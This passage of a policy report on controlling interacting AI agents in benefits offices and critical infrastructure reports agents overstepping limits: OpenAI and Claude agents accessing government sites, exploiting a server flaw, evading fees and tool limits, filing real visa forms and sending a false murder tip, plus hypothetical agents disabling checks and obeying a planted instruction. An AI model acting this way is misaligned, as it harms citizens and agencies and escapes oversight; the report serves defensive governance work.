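| The records agent, unprompted, disables a check and changes bank details | Control incident |
| The agent tries to disable the check, but the software refuses | Probably a near-miss |
| An instruction hidden in a letter makes the agent change an account | Not primarily a control incident, because an attacker directed it |
| Twenty payment agents misread the same entry and pay 300 claims twice | Unclear, because they may have broken no control |

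The definition suits agents that get around their restrictions, as happened in the summer. It fits cascades and correlated errors less well, because every agent involved may be trying to do its assigned job within its permissions. An office that recorded only control incidents could miss the failures it is most likely to have. It should also record any event in which agents together caused, or nearly caused, one of the losses on its STPA list.

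#### What the practices leave open for deployers

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, says the focus is especially on models before deployment and models with reduced safeguards. In its press release, however, NSA (2026) states that control incidents can also happen during deployment, and strongly encourages every organisation that uses the technology to adopt the practices.

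Most of the preparation in the guidance carries over easily to a benefits office, but a developer can end a test with little effect on outsiders, whereas a benefits office that stops its agents leaves thousands of people waiting for money. The order to shut down unwanted activity should therefore specify a safe state for the system to enter. Single-use infrastructure is also awkward for agents that must work on the same claimant files for years. The guidance leaves a common severity scale to future work, so two agencies could rate the same event differently. Because the office is part of government, "notify government" could mean little more than telling its own ministry. The office should name an independent recipient, such as the public auditor.

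The largest gap is in duties to affected third parties. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance recommends coordinating with affected parties and giving them a channel to report incidents. But because it is voluntary, it gives them no enforceable right to a warning, evidence or compensation. They have to rely on other sources of rights, such as privacy law or a contract, which vary from place to place.

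The benefits office could cause an incident like this or be the victim of one. It would be the victim if a supplier's agents escaped from a test and entered the claimant database. SANS asks whether an organisation's response plan covers that case and sets out whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its customers. The office can settle much of this in the supply contract, with a deadline for notice, a duty to preserve logs and a rule on who pays.

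Claimants cannot negotiate such a contract. Someone whose cheque went to Mill Lane may not know that an agent was involved, and the office holds all the evidence. The office should tell the claimant what happened, replace the money before the investigation ends, and put them in touch with a person who can correct the file. If the log has a gap at the decisive moment, the office should resolve the doubt in the claimant's favour, since only the office could have prevented the gap.

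## Limits in government services

The agents in the fictional benefits office have more authority than real governments had announced for their own agents. The table shows three real examples from late 2025 and early 2026.

| Country | What the agent does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Diia.AI, an assistant on the national services portal, issues income certificates to people who ask for one in a chat | Open to the public as a test version since September 2025 |
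| United States | Agents help Food and Drug Administration staff with multi-step work such as product reviews and inspections | In use inside the agency since December 2025, and optional for staff |
| United Kingdom | An assistant on GOV.UK, the government's website, would help job seekers find work, training and support | The government announced a pilot with Anthropic in January 2026 |

An income certificate repeats facts the state already holds, so an error in one is easier to prove than a wrongful refusal of a benefit. None of these governments announced that agents in separate agencies would settle a case together. Agents are more likely to become linked by accident, when one agency's agent writes to a record that another's reads, or when a citizen's AI assistant fills in a government form.

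### Decisions that people cannot avoid

A customer who distrusts a company's agents can often go elsewhere, but someone who needs a visa or a disability pension has only one office to apply to, and its decision binds them even if it is wrong. The office also doesn't get the warning that companies get when dissatisfied customers leave.

Public bodies have two safeguards that many companies lack. They usually have to give reasons for a decision, and people can usually appeal it. Both can reveal a fault in a group of agents if somebody looks for patterns in the complaints.

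Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what happens when nobody acts on those patterns. From 2015 to 2019, the government used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software followed fixed rules and involved no AI agents. It took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half, they appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they truthfully reported no income. The government then told people to repay the supposed overpayment unless they could disprove it.

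According to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. A royal commission later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The tax office's figures were accurate for the year as a whole. The error came from using them for a purpose they did not suit, and one agency's agent could mislead another's in the same way. Appeals did not stop the scheme either. A tribunal was already ruling against averaged debts in 2017, but the department neither challenged those rulings nor stopped averaging. People who appealed could win their cases while everyone else kept receiving the same letters. A successful appeal should therefore trigger a search for every other case with the same fault.

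### Keeping an error inside one agency

Suppose a payroll company changes the layout of its files, and the tax agency's agent reads 400 people's one-off bonuses as regular monthly pay. The benefits office's agents use the new figures to cut those people's payments on Monday. On Tuesday the housing agency's agent raises their rents, and on Wednesday the education department's agent ends their children's free school meals, bringing the total to 1,200 wrong decisions from one misreading.

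With a four-week pause before any reduction takes effect, the office sends 400 notices but keeps paying. Each notice gives the income figure, its source and the rule applied, so a recipient can see that the bonus is the problem. If one person in ten objects within two weeks, staff receive 40 objections about the same payroll company. They can then withdraw all 400 notices, including those sent to the 360 people who did not object.

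The pause works only if the notice gives the real reason. A language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the system reached its result. The office should therefore take the reasons from its log and use a model, at most, to put them in plain words.

The pause also fails if other agencies learn of the proposed cut and act on it at once. The agencies could prevent this by agreeing on four rules:

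- Every shared decision carries a label: proposed, under appeal or final. Other agencies may take something away from a person only on the basis of a final decision.
- Agencies share the underlying fact, such as a monthly income and the dates it covers, as well as the conclusion. A bare label of "ineligible" leaves the next agency nothing to check.
- Each agency records who received its data. When it corrects an entry, every recipient must reopen the decisions that relied on it.
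- Each agency names someone who can pause its side of the link at any hour.

These rules are needed because links between agencies usually fall in the federated tier that Reid and colleagues describe. The benefits office can stop its own agents but not the housing agency's, even though both agencies are part of the same government.

Pausing adverse decisions costs money. If the office delays 10,000 correct reductions averaging $35 a week by four weeks, it pays out an extra $1.4 million and may recover only part of it. The argument for accepting this cost is that the office can absorb a temporary loss more easily than a tenant can a missed rent payment. Increases and approvals can go through immediately. In cases of suspected fraud, a named official could shorten the pause.

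US courts have faced the same trade-off. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a government must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the government's costs, and allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. Agents that repeat one mistake across hundreds of cases increase the risk of error, which strengthens the argument for a pause even where the law does not require one.

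Shared errors can affect appeals too, so a person should handle each appeal and check the disputed fact with the employer or the claimant.

### Agents that stray onto government websites

Some agents access public services without being told to. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the SEC and tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). The company did not know about the incidents when they happened, according to *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (The Irish Times, 2026).

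Anthropic published a similar account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on October 9. It describes four kinds of behaviour by Anthropic's Claude models. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. It briefed the White House and notified each agency.

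In one case, Claude submitted visa applications on the State Department's live website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one application in May and 19 in August, none of which the department had processed when they were discovered. According to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026), the model was supposed to complete a practice form but went to the real site after the practice page failed to load or the model closed it.

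In another case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected webpages, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). One was the police department's tip form. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). A filter marked the message as spam before it reached detectives, according to the Associated Press's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

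Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false homicide tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. The White House said Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, so most of the delay came before the discovery. The police responded that "cases involve real victims, grieving families", the Associated Press reported.

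Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The visa applications also prompted the first action by the White House's new AI task force, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Cross writes that the task force told AI companies to disclose such behaviour immediately, make amends to those affected and cooperate with law enforcement.

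Disclosure can only begin once a company notices the behaviour, so agencies also need limits of their own:

| Event | Limit the agency could add | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An agent files a visa application | Ask the applicant to confirm it with a code sent to a phone or by post | It adds a step for every applicant |
| An agent sends a false tip | Let no agent act on an anonymous tip until a detective has found other evidence | Urgent tips need a faster route to a detective |
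| An agent gets around a fee | Check for payment every time the server releases data | The agency may have to rebuild an old website |
| An agent uses a password it found online | Replace permanent passwords with short-lived credentials | Staff and partner organisations must change how they connect |

Requiring a name on every tip would have been a poor solution because it could deter frightened witnesses. The spam filter stopped this tip, but a message with an invented name and phone number might have got through. If the police had used agents to sort tips and search records, one such message could have set off further searches about an innocent person.

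Agencies could also give developers a reliable practice copy of each important form. Developers would then rely less on improvised copies that fail when testing agents, though this would not stop every stray agent. Agencies should keep their web logs for at least six months, because companies disclosed some of these events long after they happened. An office that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have investigated the Philadelphia tip.

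### Agents that act for citizens

Many people will choose to have an AI agent deal with government for them, and public services should generally accept this. People already rely on accountants, carers and advice charities in the same way. An agent could help someone who reads poorly or cannot spend hours on hold.

The office first needs proof that an assistant is authorized to act for someone. Suppose Maria uses an assistant to renew her housing benefit. She signs in and creates a permission that names the assistant, lets it read her last claim and prepare a renewal, and expires after seven days. The permission does not let the assistant change her bank details, and Maria can cancel it online or by phone. Standards for such permissions are unfinished, as NIST's work on agent identity shows, but an office can build a simple version into its own account system.

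An assistant that has proven its authority to act for Maria can still submit false information. If it guesses her income, she could face a penalty for a statement she never saw. The office should therefore show her the few facts that affect the result before submission, and have her confirm them through a channel that the assistant does not control. She should also be able to answer "I don't know", because an agent may make up a number if the form accepts only numbers.

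The grant should also identify the assistant's company and version. Suppose one popular assistant reads "household income" as the claimant's own income and makes the same mistake in 3,000 claims. Because every claimant gave valid permission, checks on each grant would find nothing wrong. If the office can see which assistant prepared each claim, it can pause new submissions from that version and ask the 3,000 claimants only about their household income. It should keep their original application dates so that nobody loses money because of the error.

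### Floods of submissions

Agents can also overwhelm a service with requests that are individually valid. People were flooding government services with automated submissions before AI agents existed. In 2021, the New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of about 22 million public comments on US internet rules were fake. One college student used software to submit 7.7 million of them.

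Suppose an appeals office can decide 500 cases a week and normally receives 450. AI assistants then make filing so easy that 800 arrive each week. The backlog grows by 300 cases a week and reaches 3,000 after ten weeks, which is six weeks of work.

Unlike fake comments, many of the additional appeals may be justified, because people who used to give up now have help. An office that turned away valid appeals after reaching a cap could be breaking the law, and it would also block the complaints that reveal a faulty agent.

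The office can limit duplicates without limiting the right to appeal. It could allow one open case per person for each decision and attach further messages to that case. It should record the date each appeal arrives, even if nobody can read it for weeks, so that a queue never causes a missed deadline. Limiting submissions from each internet address would work badly, because 60 people may share a library's connection and one operator can use thousands of addresses.

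Officials reviewing public comments can weigh the arguments and treat 10,000 copies of one letter as one argument with an unverified number of supporters. If an agent sorts the comments, a large number of submissions should not be able to change the agent's instructions or fill the whole sample that officials read.

Scarce appointments need a different rule, because they go to whoever applies first. In Britain, where automated programs had been taking driving-test slots, the government announced in November 2025 that only learners would be able to book. This rule is simple to explain, but it also stops driving instructors from booking for their pupils. An office could instead collect requests for 24 hours, allow one per person and draw lots, so that an agent would gain nothing by applying early.

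### A route for people without agents

People should be able to get the same decision by phone, on paper or at a counter. These routes need their own staff time. If half of all appeals arrive by phone and post, and agents file the other half within minutes of each decision, a single queue ordered by arrival would put most of the phone and postal appeals last.

The office should compare waiting times and outcomes for appeals filed by agents and other appeals. Suppose 40% of appeals filed by agents succeed, compared with 25% of the others. The agents' users may have stronger cases, or the agents may write better letters. Staff can test this by having reviewers decide a sample of both kinds from short factual summaries in the same format. If the gap disappears, the office has been rewarding good writing and should help other claimants present their facts.

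This route is also a backup. An office that has closed its counters and phone lines will find it very hard to stop faulty agents without stopping the service.

### US rules on high-impact AI

The main rule for civilian use of AI in the US federal government is M-25-21, a 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) counted two such memos as of March, M-25-21 and the Biden administration's earlier version, and traced both to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

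M-25-21 has special requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves this role in deciding who receives important federal benefits, detecting benefit fraud or assessing the risk posed by visa applicants. Having a person approve the decision does not remove AI from the category. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put seven practices in place:

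- testing before deployment;
- an impact assessment, with comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system;
- monitoring after deployment;
- training for the people who operate the AI;
- human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency must safely stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. It must also publish a summary of each waiver it grants.

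Under M-25-21, AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a "principal basis" for the decision. An agency could therefore classify its eligibility agent as high-impact but not its intake agent, because intake only prepares a summary. But a mistake by the intake agent can still determine the result, so the agency should classify the whole chain of agents by the decision at its end.

None of the seven practices specifically requires testing how agents affect one another. But the memo requires a plan for reassessment after a "significant modification", which includes a change of context that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A new link to another agency's agent could reasonably count as such a modification, and agencies should write that into their policies.

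Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the seven practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The memo does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the practices.

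The memo does not cover state or city governments, so it does not bind the Philadelphia police or the state offices that run many US benefits. It covers only AI that federal agencies, or others acting on their behalf, develop, use or acquire, so Claude's visa applications fell outside it. The memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant challenging a decision in court has to rely on other law.

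### The EU AI Act's later start

The EU AI Act, which applies to companies as well as public bodies, treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Authorities that use such systems will have to monitor how they work, keep logs for at least six months, assess their effects on fundamental rights and assign competent people to oversee them.

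Most of these duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed the high-risk duties for the category that includes public benefits from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the duties start on August 2, 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted the necessary standards and guidelines to be available first. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

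The delay gives offices time to prepare, but claimants may deal with agents for at least another year before most of these protections apply. An office buying agents now could write the future duties into the contract, which would be cheaper than replacing a system that cannot keep adequate logs.

The Act has a similar problem to the one with "principal basis". It exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for an assessment, unless they profile people. An office that assesses its intake agent separately, instead of treating all its agents as one system, could therefore exempt the agent where a cascade is most likely to begin.

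### SP 800-53 and the missing multi-agent overlay

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Federal law requires US agencies to protect their information systems, and a mandatory federal standard directs them to choose controls from this catalogue. A senior official must then accept the remaining risk and authorise the system before it can operate. M-25-21 leaves that process in place, so an agency's agents need this authorisation as well as the seven practices.

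An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system by selecting controls and explaining how to apply them. In August 2025, NIST (2025) announced plans for AI overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. In January 2026 it released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which covers systems that, for example, estimate the likelihood of fraud. In October it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS. In early December, NIST's project page still listed the multi-agent overlay only as a proposed use case, with no draft.

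Agencies can use the general controls in the meantime, but they have to work out for themselves how to apply them to interacting agents:

| Existing control | Problem it addresses | What an agency should add |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | One agent can change an account and pay into it | Count actions that an agent can obtain by asking others |
| CA-3, information exchange | Agencies pass results to one another | Label proposed decisions and send out corrections |
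| SC-5, denial-of-service protection | Outside agents flood a form | Slow the flood without rejecting valid claims |
| SI-17, fail-safe procedures | Agents fail or lose contact | Keep approved payments going by other means |

The planned overlays focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. They could help stop an outsider from altering a tax record or taking a benefits website offline. They would be less useful against an error like Robodebt's, where authorised software wrongly used accurate annual income figures to work out people's fortnightly income. To prevent that kind of error, an agency needs people who understand the benefit rules to test the software's decisions.

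## Limits in critical infrastructure

Staff can often restore a benefits office's records, but a wrong command to a pump, valve or generator in a waterworks or power grid can injure people or wreck equipment within seconds. Engineers have long built these systems so that dangerous commands fail no matter who sends them, which also protects against AI agents. This protection is much weaker when many agents act at the same moment and each action would be safe on its own.

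### Where AI sits in a plant

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Engineers often describe it with the Purdue model, which ranks a company's systems by their distance from the physical process. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, uses the model to show where each kind of AI is typically found.

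| Level | Contents | Example in a waterworks | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and moving devices | Flow meters and valves | Predictive models learn from the data |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that sets a pump's speed | Small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The human operator's screen for the filters | Predictive models that warn of equipment faults |
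| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The store of past readings | Predictive models for maintenance, and recommendations to human operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Work orders and budgets | Language models and agents |

A predictive model estimates one thing from past readings, such as the chance that a bearing will fail, so it is much easier to test than an agent that chooses its own steps. The table describes common practice and does not forbid connecting an agent to level 2, though other parts of the guidance argue against it.

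### Safety decisions, data and failsafes

CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because the models can invent plausible but false information. People remain responsible for physical safety. The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

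Human approval only helps if there is time for it. A power grid's frequency can leave its legal range in about a second, which is too fast for a person, and probably a language model, to respond, so conventional automation has to handle such events. Agents are better suited to decisions that can wait at least several minutes, such as the next day's pumping schedule.

CISA recommends that the plant push readings out to the AI system, so the system needs no standing access to the plant. Data sent to a business network should pass through one-way transfers and an audited holding area. A pump-scheduling agent could then receive tank levels every five minutes without being able to reach the pumps.

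Every process that uses AI needs a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that trigger the switch. A water company might return its pumps to a fixed timetable whenever the AI's demand forecast is wrong by more than 15% for an hour. Staff should add the AI system's possible failures, and ways to bypass it, to their existing safety procedures.

The guidance also warns that AI can increase the risk of cascading failure by making actions more dependent on one another. For example, if a tank normally holds eight hours' worth of water and an agent keeps only two hours' worth to save electricity, staff have six fewer hours to repair a broken pump. Otherwise, the guidance mostly concerns adding one AI system to one plant, so it offers little help with agents that affect one another.

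### Limits that hold whatever an agent asks

Suppose one agent misplaces a decimal point in a water-quality report, and a second agent relies on the report to request 15 milligrams of chlorine per litre instead of 1.5. If engineers have set a hard range of 0.5 to 2 milligrams per litre in the controller, the controller will reject the request. It can do this without detecting the cascade or the agents' involvement, but the protection holds only if agents cannot change the range.

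An independent safety system has its own sensor, logic and shut-off valve. It stops the dosing if chlorine reaches a dangerous level, even if the main controller has failed. If the two systems share a sensor, one false reading can cause both to fail.

A one-way data link can use hardware to ensure that data flows only out of the plant. The plant's side has only a transmitter and the office's side has only a receiver, so no command can travel back over the link. However, a human operator who types an agent's advice into the controls creates a return path, so the map of links should include that person.

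The last resort is to run the plant by hand, which takes practice. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. A New York audit of utilities' use of AI also listed "growing dependency" as a risk, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

| Limit | Interaction failures it stops | Failures it misses |
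|---|---|---|
| Hard range in the controller | An error that grows between agents and ends in an extreme setting | A wrong setting inside the range, such as too little chlorine for dirty water |
| Independent safety system | Any mix of commands that brings the measured quantity to a dangerous level | Harm that none of its sensors measures |
| One-way link | Commands from agents in the office, including any that an attacker planted | Bad advice that a person enters by hand |
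| Manual operation | Agents that have failed or that staff have stopped | A failure at more sites than staff can run |

Companies may plan for manual operation at only one broken site at a time. A company with 40 pumping stations and eight trained people can manage that easily. But a bad update to a model shared by all 40 stations could leave each person with five stations to run. The company should either rehearse a failure at many sites at once or let conventional automation take over most of them.

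None of the four limits reliably prevents actions that are individually permitted but harmful together. Suppose 30 of the stations have agents that refill tanks when electricity is cheap, and each station draws 400 kilowatts (kW). The price falls at midnight and all 30 start, drawing 12 megawatts (MW) from a local network with 8 MW to spare. Every pump is within its range and no tank overflows, so the waterworks' own safety systems detect nothing. A shared cap of 20 stations running at once would prevent the overload.

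### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

Protective limits can cause a synchronised failure if thousands of devices have the same setting. Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. The frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use, and falls when they produce less. Until 2011, solar installations in Germany switched off automatically at 50.2 Hz. This was sensible for a single rooftop because it removed some of the surplus.

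By then Germany had many rooftop solar panels. According to BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry, a study found that about 9,000 MW of solar power could shut down abruptly on a sunny day, while the reserve for the whole connected European grid could replace at most 3,000 MW. The surplus of power would have become a severe shortage, and the grid's frequency would have dropped sharply. At 49.5 Hz, a second shared setting would have disconnected wind farms and other plants with a total capacity of 27,000 MW, making the shortage worse.

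The solar inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, exchanged no messages and affected one another only through the frequency they all measured. Any one of them, tested alone, would have worked as designed.

Everyday operation did not expose the fault either. *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, notes that losing a major export cable raised the frequency by only about 0.135 Hz. The frequency passed the threshold in a much rarer event on November 4, 2006, when the continental grid split into three parts, one of which had too much power. Wind farms there disconnected near 50.2 Hz and then reconnected without control, which brought some areas close to collapse. ENTSO-E judged that the same event in 2012, with far more solar power on the grid, would have caused a total blackout.

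The repair took years. New German installations had better settings from May 2011, but ENTSO-E reported plans to upgrade 315,000 older ones. According to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014), Germany had retrofitted about 200,000 by August 2014, after delays because network companies, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. About 21,000 more facilities needed their 49.5 Hz setting corrected.

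Inverters now reduce their output in stages as the frequency rises, which has been mandatory across Europe since 2018, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*. If the 9,000 MW had switched off evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz, each rise of 0.1 Hz would have removed about 700 MW, well within the reserve. Spain never had this problem because its larger renewable plants disconnected at different frequencies and the small ones stayed on up to 51 Hz.

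Agents that share an instruction such as "stop if the pressure exceeds 6 bar" could all stop at once, repeating Germany's mistake. Operators can reduce this risk by giving the agents staggered thresholds or having each respond in proportion to the pressure, which is much cheaper to do before deployment than afterwards.

### Britain's random delay for car chargers

Britain acted earlier on a similar risk from electric cars. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require smart chargers to wait, by default, for a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start charging or change their rate. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely.

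Suppose electricity becomes cheap at midnight and 300,000 chargers respond, each drawing 7 kW:

300,000 × 7 kW = 2,100 MW

| Maximum delay | Demand added each second | Demand after one minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 2,100 MW in the first second | 2,100 MW |
| 600 seconds | 3.5 MW | 210 MW |
| 1,800 seconds | 1.2 MW | 70 MW |

A sudden increase in demand unbalances the grid as much as losing the same amount of generation. NESO, which runs the British electricity system, gives 1,800 MW as the largest sudden loss of supply in its *National Electricity Transmission System Security and Quality of Supply Standard* (2026). About 257,000 chargers starting together would add that much demand, and 300,000 would add 300 MW more.

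The reserve on hand can be smaller than the standard's figure. According to EDF Energy, it was 1,400 MW in September 2025, enough to cover the loss of a cable to Denmark, then the largest single risk. It would have taken only 200,000 chargers to match that reserve.

The speed of the fall depends on inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning machines, which resists changes in frequency. Before any reserves respond, the frequency falls at this rate:

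rate of fall = missing power × 50 Hz ÷ (2 × stored energy)

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, has approved a minimum of 120,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, according to its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025). At that level, a sudden 2,100 MW increase in demand would make the frequency fall by 2,100 × 50 ÷ 240,000 = 0.44 Hz per second. It would reach the lower legal limit of 49.5 Hz in just over a second unless fast reserves slowed the fall. NESO has proposed reducing the minimum to 102,000 megawatt-seconds, at which the frequency would fall by 0.51 Hz per second.

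With a delay of up to 600 seconds, the grid has to absorb only 3.5 MW in the first second. But the delay does not reduce the total, so power stations and batteries still have to supply another 210 MW every minute for ten minutes. If that much power is unavailable, a delay alone is not enough.

#### Chargers that skip the delay

The delay does not apply if the owner or user overrides it, or if the charger has already had an equivalent delay. The override lets a driver in a hurry charge at once. A household's AI assistant might also use it routinely to get cheap electricity a few minutes sooner, and if many assistants did so, their chargers would again start together. Manufacturers could require a person to confirm each override.

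Chargers are also exempt from the delay while they provide "response DSR services", paid demand response that helps balance the grid. *Smart charge point regulations explained*, by the charger manufacturer myenergi, describes companies that pause customers' charging when demand is extremely high. The exemption is reasonable, because a charger that waits ten minutes is useless in an emergency. But it removes the delay from chargers that one company can command as a group. If that company's agent misread a signal, it could switch all of them at once. The company therefore needs a shared cap on how many megawatts its chargers can switch per second, enforced by a program outside the agent.

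The Purdue model offers little protection here, because home chargers are not part of the grid company's plant. An electricity-trading agent on a business network can change the grid's frequency through customers' equipment without sending any commands to a power station.

### How utilities use agents now

In most published examples, electricity companies don't give agents direct control. CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, has a prototype that helps engineers process requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. According to CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, the tool looks for anomalies in each request, identifies the affected parts of the grid and recommends next steps based on procedures and similar past cases.

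Several agents share this work, including one that extracts keywords. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the supplier, OATI, was testing each agent separately and planned to test them in parallel before integrating them step by step. OATI expects to have "hundreds of agents" eventually.

Agents that review grid maintenance requests need to be tested together as well as separately, because the requests interact. Taking either line A or line B out of service may be safe, but taking out both could overload line C. Agents that review each request separately could recommend both. A simulation of the grid with all the proposed outages would reveal the overload. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid*, from the US national laboratory NLR, describes work on agents and on fast approximate models that screen many scenarios. Detailed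 simulations and human review remain part of the checks.

*AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) describes how staff at Southern Nuclear, a US company that runs nuclear power stations, use an agent when reviewing plant performance figures. The company's slides list four full agents in production and more than 80 "Lite" agents. These uses are less risky than operating a reactor, but dozens of small agents could affect one another if they read and edit the same maintenance records.

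The clearest reported result is a financial saving at NextEra, a large US electricity company. NextEra credits an AI tool that schedules power stations and outages with saving customers over $20 million in the first part of 2026, according to POWER Magazine's *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (2026). The figure comes from the company and does not measure how often the tool makes mistakes. Utility Dive reports that Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, uses an agent platform for financial forecasting but intends to leave accountability and risk management to people.

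Agents may soon work closer to the controls of critical infrastructure. The Telstra trial already lets them move critical network applications during an outage. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US government's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time. One obstacle is that companies cannot always audit an AI system's output, according to Utility Dive's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026).

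### When a supplier's update escapes change control

Utilities usually test and approve changes to important systems before making them. In North America, a mandatory security standard called CIP-010 requires electricity companies to keep a baseline record of the systems it covers, including installed software, and to control changes from that baseline. *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a supplier can change an AI tool's behaviour by updating its model, without altering the baseline.

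This can easily happen when the model runs on the supplier's computers. The utility's own software stays the same, so a comparison with the baseline shows no change and nobody files a change request. A human operator may start to receive different recommendations. Ampyx Cyber gives two other examples: a supplier activates an extra function in software the utility already uses, and an employee links an approved tool to another data source.

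The standards offer little direct help because almost all of them predate generative AI and neither permit nor prohibit it, according to a post on Energy Central. Utilities can make up for much of this through contracts. CISA recommends requiring suppliers to explain the AI features in their products, say where the models run and report signs that the AI could give improper advice. Customers should also be able to switch AI features off.

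A utility should also insist on keeping its current model version until it has tested the next one. Its baseline should include the model version, standing instructions, data sources and permissions. To test an update, staff should first replay past cases twice through the current version to see how much its answers vary. They can then replay the same cases through the new version. By the rule of three, replaying 300 independent cases gives a 95% chance of detecting an update that changes 1% of recommendations.

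Even if every utility does this well, a shared supplier could still cause several to fail at once. If 40 utilities accept the same update on the same night, a fault that all their tests missed reaches all of them together. The supplier should stagger the update, as the benefits office could for its groups of payment agents, and send it to neighbouring grids at different times.

### When operators react to the same signal

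Limits that are safe for each company can also add up to an unsafe total. Suppose three charging companies each control 100,000 of the 300,000 chargers, and each caps its sudden changes at 700 MW, half the 1,400 MW reserve of September 2025. If all three companies' agents respond to the same fall in price, they can add 2,100 MW of demand, although no company has exceeded its cap or can see what the others are doing.

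Large computing sites already pose a related problem. On May 4, 2026, NERC (2026), which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued its highest level of alert about them after some customers cut their electricity use by large amounts within seconds. NERC asked grid companies to report their progress on a set of essential actions. These sudden changes in demand can happen without AI agents, but agents that shift computing work in response to electricity prices could make them more frequent.

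Random delays spread out when chargers start but don't reduce how many respond. Suppose wind farms have 600 MW to spare and the price drops. If all 300,000 chargers respond, they use 2,100 MW, the price jumps and the agents may all switch them off again. A delay can make this worse, because more agents decide to start charging before the price reflects the chargers already waiting.

One remedy is to have each charger respond with a probability equal to the spare power divided by the possible response:

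600 ÷ 2,100 = 0.29

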